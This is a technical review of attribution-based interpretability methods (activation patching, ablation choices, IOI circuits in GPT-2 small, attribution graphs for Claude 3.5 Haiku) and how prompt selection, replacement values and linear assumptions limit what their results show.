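# Limits of attribution-based interpretability: prompts, repeated measurement and linear assumptions

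## How an attribution analysis is done and what it assumes

Attribution-based interpretability is a group of methods for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output. Each method assigns shares of the output to parts inside the network, so that a researcher can say how much each part raised or lowered it. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Because these computations come from training and not from a programmer, researchers have to find them by experiment. Anthropic tried one of these methods, attribution graphs, in the 2026 alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, so the reliability of such methods now matters for judgements about models in use.

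### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change them. If one token's logit is 4 higher than another's, that token is about 55 times (e⁴) as probable, whatever the other logits are.

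The models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which runs from the first layer to the last. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the stream is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far.

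Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one (its attention pattern), and what to carry over from them. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They pass its vector through many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to try out these methods, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

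If *x* is the stream that enters an attention layer of GPT-2 small, and *h*₁ to *h*₁₂ are the outputs of its heads, the stream that leaves the layer is

*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*),

a way of writing the model that follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Rescaling aside, that multiplication is linear, so each term of the sum has its own separate effect on each logit. This is why it makes sense to speak of shares at all. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put the point in terms of what a component can do: it can easily add 1 to the gap between two logits, but it cannot easily multiply the gap by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points.

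### What receives the shares

The simplest candidates are the model's built-in components: attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons, and the connections (edges) between them. They need no extra training. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that a whole head or MLP block plays many unrelated roles in different texts. Single neurons are often not much better, because many are polysemantic, meaning they become active on a mixture of unrelated things that no short label fits.

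Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five input quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was zero most of the time, the network stored more than two, along directions that were not at right angles. Such directions interfere with one another, but the interference causes little error if the quantities rarely occur together. Storing more quantities than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. If large models do the same, a concept corresponds to a direction spread across many neurons, and inspecting neurons one by one reveals only mixtures of concepts. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

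The usual remedy is to train a second network, a dictionary, that re-expresses the model's activations in units called features, each active on few inputs. The original dictionary for attribution graphs is the cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature contributes to its own layer and to later ones. Training penalises both the distance from the true MLP output and the amount of feature activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. Only a tiny fraction of features are active at once, on the order of a hundred per token position according to Ameisen and colleagues. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active, and the labels are often recognisable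 concepts, such as a place, a rhyme or the start of an acronym.

### Ablating one head, patching one head

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task used in much of this work. One of its prompts reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The correct answer is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. This answer is a single token, so it is easy to score, and a script can generate as many prompts as needed by filling names, places and objects into a sentence frame. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task for similar reasons.

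The standard score is the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its probability averaged only 49% because other words also receive some of the probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, probably because a third word sometimes scores higher than both names.

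An example measurement uses the prompt above as the clean prompt and "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the corrupted one. The corrupted prompt differs by one word, which makes "John" the right answer. Suppose a late attention head, head A, adds 3 to the logit of whichever name is right. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Mary's logit | John's logit | Logit difference |
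|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Clean prompt, head A set to zero | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, head A's output copied from the corrupted run | 12 | 14 | −2 |

In the third row, the researcher ablates head A by overwriting its output with zeros. Mary's score falls from 4 to 1, so the head was contributing 4 − 1 = 3. Instead of zeros, the researcher can use the head's average output over many prompts or its output on another input.

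The last row is an activation patch. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, saves head A's output, then runs the clean prompt again and replaces head A's output with the saved one. Mary's logit falls by 3 and John's rises by 3, so the effect is 4 − (−2) = 6. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, summarizes the procedure as two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. Researchers can also copy outputs from the clean run into the corrupted one to see which ones restore the right answer.

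So head A scores 3 by ablation and 6 by patching, and neither number is a mistake. Zero ablation compares the head with no head, while patching compares it with the same head writing the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching because the sentences in a matched pair differ only in one cue. What the two sentences share (English, a shop, two people, a gift) therefore doesn't affect the result.

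In a real model, every layer after head A takes the altered stream as input, so the measured effect includes how those layers respond. The example leaves this out. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the direct effect from the rest. It sends the altered output to only one chosen destination, and so measures the effect of a single edge instead of a whole head.

### Circuits from many prompts

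One prompt pair tells little about a behaviour, so researchers usually repeat the measurement on many pairs and average. If patching head A has effects of 6, 5, 1 and 4 on four pairs (invented again), its score is 4. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives the general form. For a component *e*, with *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) as its effect on the clean prompt *x* and corrupted prompt *x*′, the target is the expected value

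μ(*e*) = E[*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′)]

over all the prompt pairs that stand for the behaviour. From the estimated scores the researcher then selects a circuit, a subset of components and their connections that supposedly produces the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for earlier heads with a large direct effect on the heads already found. They found 26 heads in seven classes, about 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. Three classes do the main computation. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads, named after the subject S, use that signal to lower the attention that later heads pay to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLP layers intact, 87% of the full model's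 average logit difference remained. This percentage is the measure of the circuit's faithfulness here.

A search of this kind takes a long time by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned much of it into an algorithm, ACDC, which starts at the output and moves back through the model edge by edge. At each edge it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and computes, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it out,

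*s* = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with the edge overwritten),

where *M* is the score. If the size of *s* falls below a preset threshold, the algorithm deletes the edge for good; otherwise it keeps the edge and goes on to the ones that feed it. With a threshold of 0.5, an edge with an effect of 0.3 disappears and an edge with an effect of 2 stays. *M* can be the logit difference, but according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) the more common choice is KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's entire distribution over next tokens has moved.

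### Attribution graphs from one prompt

An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and uses features instead of components. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to continue the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its answer is "Austin". This seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might take both steps, or it might have learned a direct association between the two cities during training.

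The researchers build a local replacement model, a version of Haiku rewritten for a single prompt. Transcoder features replace the MLP neurons, error nodes supply whatever part of the MLP outputs the features fail to reconstruct, and the attention patterns stay fixed at their values on that prompt. The rewritten model therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, active features, errors and candidate outputs. Each edge records how much one node adds to another, which is essentially the first node's activity times a weight fixed for that prompt.

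The full graph is far too large to read; even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm therefore drops the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained. What is left can still run to hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a researcher groups features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. All that counts there is that the word begins with D, so they go into one supernode. The same treatment of the Dallas prompt yields roughly this:

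```
[Dallas] ────> [Texas] ──────────────┐
    │                                v
    └───────── shortcut ──────> [say Austin] ────> output: Austin
                                     ^
[capital] ───> [say a capital] ──────┘
```

Each box is a supernode. "Say Austin" stands for features that raise the logit of that word, and "say a capital" for features that do the same for capitals in general. The graph shows both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that skips the intermediate step, so on this graph both guesses about the model were right. In a later replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describe the same pattern in a much weaker model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a slightly differently worded prompt.

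They also call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores capitals in general. The IOI circuit supports a broader claim because it is based on an average over a whole class of sentences, but its units are coarser. The numbers also differ in kind, since an ablation or a patch measures what the model did when someone intervened on it, while a graph edge is a contribution calculated inside a rewritten copy of the model, before any intervention.

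### The steps, and what each takes for granted

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a workflow common to many circuit studies, in which researchers specify a behaviour with a data set and a score, then run patching experiments to find the parts of the model that matter for it. The procedure below adds some detail and extends the workflow to attribution graphs.

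1. Choose the prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, while a graph begins from one sentence that the researcher finds interesting. The assumption is that the mechanism at work on these prompts is the one behind the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

2. Choose a replacement value and a score. For ablations Wang and colleagues used a head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the fact that a name belongs in that place. In a graph the score is the logit of the output token under study, and a replacement value comes in only later, with the interventions. This step assumes that the replacement takes away the information in question and nothing else, and that the score tracks the behaviour and nothing else.

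3. Measure. Patching every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 144,000 patched runs, and far more if the researcher treats token positions separately, which is why many studies estimate the effects from gradients instead. A graph gets all its edges by calculation from the local replacement model. The assumption is that the number obtained for a part reflects what that part does when the model runs undisturbed.

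4. Add up. A component study averages the effects over prompts and then treats a set of high-scoring parts as jointly responsible for the output; in a graph, the incoming edges of a feature sum to its input. Adding up in this way assumes that a part has a typical importance for the behaviour which an average can capture, and that the contributions of separate parts combine by simple addition.

5. Draw the graph. The researcher sets a threshold, discards what falls below it, names what is left and, with features, sorts it into supernodes. Here the assumption is that the discarded material does no essential work and that the names describe what the remaining parts do.

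6. Intervene. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings first and only then changed activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left "say a capital" largely as it was and made the model name other state capitals; putting California features in place of the Texas ones produced "Sacramento". The assumption is that a model which responds as the graph predicts does so because it contains the mechanism in the graph.

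7. Repeat on new inputs. The IOI circuit depends on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both do, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. A check like this assumes that the new inputs differ from the old ones in ways that would expose a wrong account.

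## Choosing the prompts

A circuit or graph describes what the model does on the prompts used to find it, and researchers choose those prompts under tight constraints. Studies that average patching effects over many prompt pairs usually require that the model answers correctly, that the answer is a single token, that the clean and corrupted prompts differ in only one cue, and that token positions line up across examples. These constraints have good practical reasons, but each one narrows what the result describes.

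### The four requirements on IOI

Researchers want right answers because they usually want to explain how the model succeeds at something. Right answers also matter for patching. If the model already wrongly prefers "John" on the clean prompt, copying in activations from a run where "John" is right may change very little. This problem is rare with GPT-2 small on IOI because the model almost always prefers the right name, but some researchers filter the prompts anyway. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, kept only the IOI prompts that the model under study got right.

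A circuit found this way explains the model's right answers, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also explains the errors. The paper compared the name that each circuit ranks higher with the one that the full GPT-2 small ranks higher, and counted the model's right and wrong answers separately. With everything outside the circuit set to average values, circuits from four methods agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of its right answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduced 15.2% of the errors, although it scored 0.956 out of 1 on a normalised version of the usual average logit difference.

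The average hides the problem because errors are rare. If the model gets 0.7% of prompts wrong, a circuit that matches 99.5% of its right answers and 15.2% of its wrong ones still agrees with it on 98.9% of all prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors were simply close calls, which any small disturbance would flip, by comparing them with right answers that the model had reached by equally narrow margins. The gap shrank on several multiple-choice tasks, but some of it remained in every IOI setting. They then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of matching size did worse. So at least in this case, many of the errors had identifiable causes in heads that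 the original search had left out.

The single-token requirement exists because one forward pass gives the logits for only one next token. If a name takes two tokens, the score of the second depends on the first already being in the prompt, so no single logit represents the whole name. Wang and colleagues therefore used only names, places and objects that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens, which favours common English words. Their circuit is not direct evidence of how the model handles rarer names made of several tokens.

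The single-token requirement also limits which models a researcher can compare, because models split text into tokens differently. Zhang and colleagues ran a subtraction task on Llama-3.1 8B but not on Gemma-2 or Qwen-2.5, which split numbers into digits. Researchers also have to study longer behaviours through a single token. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" that begins its refusals ("I apologize"), which they considered a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. Their graph does not cover the rest of the reply.

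For the third requirement, the researcher's choice of which cue to change matters a lot. The pair in the patching example above differs in who gives the drink, but both prompts repeat a name. A head that detects only *that* some name occurs twice, and not which one, does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect even if the model needs it. The corrupted prompts of Wang and colleagues have three different, unrelated names, so patching the same head would have an effect. Both designs are valid, but the first isolates how the model tells the two names apart, while the second also includes how it notices a repetition. Haklay and colleagues faced this difficulty with a gender-bias task. They could have written the corrupted prompts in several ways, each favouring different components, so they used averages over four types of prompt instead.

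Tokens have to line up across prompts because researchers copy and average activations position by position. If the corrupted prompt has a two-token name near the start where the clean prompt has a one-token name, every later word shifts by one position, and a patch at "gave" inserts what the model computed for the word before it. Averaging over several templates causes a similar problem, because the tenth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another. Wang and colleagues averaged within one template at a time. To combine templates, they defined positions by role, such as the second mention of the subject or the last token of the prompt. This works because all IOI sentences have a similar structure, which is not true of most text.

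Many automatic methods avoid the issue by adding up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues describe two errors this causes, illustrated here with invented numbers. An edge with effects of 5 and −5 at two positions would total zero and drop out. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of eight positions would total 8 and outrank an edge with a single effect of 6. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared rankings that are open to each error with rankings that avoid it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% for the first error and 17.5% for the second. Applying the same ranking rule to different subsets of the data changed the list by less than 4%.

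With all four requirements, the IOI circuit accounts for how GPT-2 small picks the correct one of two common, single-token names in sentences with a fixed structure.

### Tests outside the template

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. They identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the letter, and found that some of the heads rely at least partly on a feature for "the Nth item in an enumeration". On ordinary questions B is always the second option, so a head that tracks the letter looks the same as one that tracks the position in the list. When the researchers randomised the labels, their explanation proved only partial.

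Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the IOI sentence itself. On the account by Wang and colleagues, the circuit follows a three-step algorithm that finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. The algorithm has no answer if both names are repeated, and Nainani and colleagues made this happen by inserting "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink. Wang and colleagues had tried only the full model on sentences of this kind. Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit, on 200 prompts of each type, and measured average logit differences:

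| Prompts | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The model performed worse on the new prompts, while the circuit performed almost as well as before, so the circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. This happened because researchers test a circuit by ablating every path outside it, including the paths from all names except the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. Those paths matter little on ordinary prompts, where only "John" repeats. On the new prompts "Mary" repeats too, but ablating the paths removes that information, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. One of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the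 second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.

Nainani and colleagues still read their results as evidence that the circuit is surprisingly general. When they repeated the path patching on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads. Adding 10 edges for the second "Mary", or 20 when the name occurs three times, gave circuits that reach about 77% of the model's score. Their reading seems fair for the heads, but finding the same heads doesn't make the three-step algorithm correct for these sentences. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit gets the right answer would have missed the discrepancy.

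A circuit can also fail on sentences that do fit the template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases instead of the average. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

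Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. The two researchers suggest, as a plausible hypothesis, that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four pairs involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. Half of the ten also share the same corrupted prompt, about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden. The data set contains only eight objects, so it can't be used to tell how the circuit performs on others.

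One might object that the test was unfair, because the corrupted prompts could differ from the clean ones in place and object as well as in names. This breaks the one-cue requirement that researchers had followed when they found the circuit. With properly matched pairs, the mean divergence falls to 0.59. The two researchers reply that nothing in the explanation by Wang and colleagues depends on the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. Both points seem right to me insofar as they concern different claims. The matched test suits a claim about names with all else equal, while the unmatched test suits the broader claim that these heads are how the model does the task.

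Even the matched pairs include bad failures. The worst lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and in such cases the circuit confidently repeats the subject or predicts a name from the corrupted prompt. A circuit for another task, completing a span of years with a later year, did much better. Its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

Later work gives reason to doubt that there is a single IOI circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into clear groups. The groups depend heavily on which name comes first in GPT-2 small, and on minor changes of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. Heads receive different information in different groups, so the model identifies the right name in different ways. IOI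 data sets normally mix both name orders, so a circuit averaged over them merges mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Nainani and colleagues had seen a sign of this in their altered sentences, where one early head attended mostly to whichever name came first.

### How Anthropic selected its cases

An attribution graph needs only one prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to align positions across examples or write a template. But the researcher still has to choose the prompt, and can try many before publishing one. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, though they found the figure hard to quantify precisely. They said that their published examples were success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

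One of the cases is a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

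Lindsey and colleagues defend the selection by presenting the cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Selection doesn't weaken that kind of evidence. One well-tested counterexample is enough to refute the claim that language models always improvise their rhymes, however many other poems the researchers set aside. They also say that they tried to run their validation experiments only after settling on a case, which would keep them from choosing cases by how well the interventions worked.

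However, an existence proof doesn't establish how common a mechanism is. Suppose a team tries 100 prompts, gets readable graphs for 25, and sees multi-step reasoning in all 25. The share of the 100 prompts that involve multi-step reasoning could be anything from 25% to 100%. The team can't assume that the other 75 resemble the 25, because their graphs may be unreadable due to a difference in mechanism. For example, prompts where the important computation happens in attention tend to produce unreadable graphs.

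An existence proof also gives no basis for drawing conclusions from a search that finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues accept this for safety audits. They expect that their method would very likely miss important computations, and they think a search that found no problem should only very modestly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous.

### Contrasting prompts for suppressed features

An attribution graph shows only the features that are active on its prompt, so a graph of a single prompt, even a well-chosen one, can leave out something essential. Sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature is inactive, and the graph has no node for that feature. Ameisen and colleagues point out that tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, far too many to inspect one by one.

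The remedy is to add a second prompt on which the feature is active. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". Asked the same about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features active on the Batkin prompt. These appear to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. On the Jordan prompt they were off or weaker. Because the Batkin prompt had shown which features to look for, the researchers could trace their suppression on the Jordan prompt to features for known people and known answers.

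They tested this by turning features up or down. When they turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many of the effects needed very strong interventions. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

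The contrast did help explain a natural mistake. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active on this prompt, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to activate these features, even though the model lacked information about his papers.

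The prompts in a contrast pair can also differ in more than one cue. Jordan and Batkin differ in fame, but also in everything the model has learned about Jordan, so a difference between the two runs might have to do with basketball. Comparing several known and unknown names reduces this risk, but however many pairs researchers use, they must already suspect that familiarity matters. Ameisen and colleagues regard exploration without a hypothesis as one of the main benefits of their graphs, and acknowledge that adding inactive features by hand loses some of that benefit. As future work, they suggest searching instead for features that a single ablation would switch on.

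### Loosening the requirements

The most developed attempt to move component studies beyond templates comes from Haklay and colleagues, who replace exact token positions with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every example. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the subject span, and in another sentence the longer "Black Plague" fills it. The method computes a score for each edge at each token position, adds up the scores within each span, and averages over examples. Sentences of different lengths can then contribute to one circuit that still distinguishes between positions.

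A language model can write the schema and apply it. In their pipeline, the model drafts three schemas from different samples of the data and merges them, and a program rejects the result if it fits less than 80% of the sampled examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well enough, but Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not. The schemas improved when the pipeline also marked the tokens that most influenced the model under study. The language model then put the first two and last two digits of the starting year into separate spans, as in the researchers' hand-made schema, instead of putting all four into one. Circuits found with the model-written schemas matched the full model's predictions about as often as those from hand-made schemas, and needed far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position.

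The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so "John gave Mary a drink" and "Mary got a drink from John" can't share a schema that labels giver and receiver. The researchers still had to choose the corrupted prompts or averages, the score, and which examples to keep. This can take a lot of preparation. For their gender-bias task, they took 33 templates from an existing benchmark and added "The pronoun … refers to the" to each, so that the next word would show how the model resolved the pronoun. Here they kept only prompts that the model got *wrong* because of bias, since they wanted to explain the bias. The first requirement should therefore be that the model shows the behaviour under study, whether its answer is right or wrong.

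*CircuitKIT* (2026), a library of thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms, automates some of the routine work by turning a user's structured data set into a discovery task without new code each time. The user still has to supply the data, and so decides which examples represent the behaviour.

The tracing method of Franco and colleagues does not need corrupted prompts. It starts from the components that directly push the output in a chosen direction, such as towards the right name. For each attention head among them, it looks for the earlier outputs that made the head attend to a particular token, by removing the most influential ones in turn until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure on the components that wrote those outputs. Each prompt needs only one forward pass, so a researcher can trace every prompt separately and compare the circuits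 afterwards. The researcher still has to choose the prompts, the output direction and the threshold, although the method has defaults for the threshold.

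## Choosing what replaces a removed part and how to score the effect

After choosing the prompts, the researcher has to decide what replaces a removed part and how to score the change in the output. Head A in the first example had an effect of 3 when set to zero and 6 when patched, so it looked important either way. In other cases, these choices determine whether a head looks helpful or harmful, or whether a search finds it.

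### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation measures what happens if the part writes nothing. Mean ablation keeps whatever the averaged prompts have in common, so the result shows how much the model depends on the part's information about this particular prompt. Resample ablation copies the part's output from another, randomly chosen prompt and measures the harm from having information about the wrong prompt. Some papers also use "resample ablation" for activation patching, where the other prompt is the matched corrupted one.

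Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". Head B adds 5 to the logit of "are" after a plural subject ("The keys") and 1 after a singular one ("The key"), so it adds 3 on average over equal numbers of both. The score is the right verb's logit minus the wrong verb's, and the clean score is 6 on the plural prompt and 4 on the singular one. These numbers are invented.

| Replacement for head B's output | Effect on the plural prompt | Effect on the singular prompt |
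|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Mean over both kinds (3) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Value from the opposite prompt | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

On the singular prompt, head B looks harmful under zero ablation and helpful under mean ablation. Zero ablation removes both the head's constant lean towards "are" and its information about the subject, and on this prompt the lean hurts more than the information helps. Mean ablation leaves the lean in place. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. If the researcher averaged over plural prompts only, the mean would be 5 and mean-ablating head B on a plural prompt would have no effect.

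Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar discrepancy in a model whose algorithm they knew in advance, because it was compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the positions of the characters. These positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another prompt, but it looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information.

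This had made some search algorithms look worse than they were. The ACDC paper had compared the results of three algorithms with the circuit that zero ablation requires, although all three used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resample ablation requires, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that a set of prompts alone does not define a task, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given.

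### Replacements that mislead later layers

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing part of a model can lower its performance. The first is deletion, in which later layers lose information that they need. Only this effect reflects what the part was contributing. The second is spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or gets a combination of signals that no training text produced.

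All the replacements in the table can spoof. Head B never writes 0 or 3, so the later layers may not respond sensibly to either value. It writes 1 only after singular subjects, so on a plural prompt a 1 conflicts with the signals from other heads. Matched prompts share most of their words, which keeps the conflict small but can't remove it.

Miller and colleagues examined a task in which the language model Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every activation with an average, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, the model was never right, and the circuit under test also scored 0%. The researchers who had found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to reproduce the whole computation,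 so this result doesn't refute them.

Random noise can cause similar trouble. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps a key word or phrase for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The other adds strong random noise to the vectors that encode the original word or phrase. They then restored clean activations and measured how much the model's output recovered. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects in the middle MLP layers were two to five times as large with noise as with swaps.

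On IOI, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to it as usual. When noise is added to that word instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the entire logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the cue.

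Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results with noise are illusory. Swaps gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks. They recommend swaps wherever the tokens line up, and they also recommend trying corruptions of different words, because corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first mention of each name revealed all three with almost every technique.

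Li and Janson tried to minimise spoofing. Their optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant vector that does the least damage on average over the task. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, measuring damage as the KL divergence from the full model's output. A constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so deletion is still complete. Zero, mean and resample ablation also remove all of that information, so any damage they do beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

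For the median attention head or MLP block on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the median component's measured importance under zero ablation was spoofing. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage to the median component as patching from a corrupted prompt, so matched prompts already avoid much of the problem. Optimal ablation and patching also ranked components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and patching.

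The choice of replacement also affects whole circuits. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the best one under optimal ablation diverged from the full model 32% less than the best one under corrupted-prompt patching and 88% less than the best under resample ablation. Under optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search improved on Wang and colleagues' hand-made IOI circuit by only 29%, so that circuit looks close to the best possible for its size. Under the other methods, they found smaller circuits with 84–85% less divergence than the hand-made one. They take this as support for optimal ablation, because Wang and colleagues had chosen their circuit with a detailed understanding of the task.

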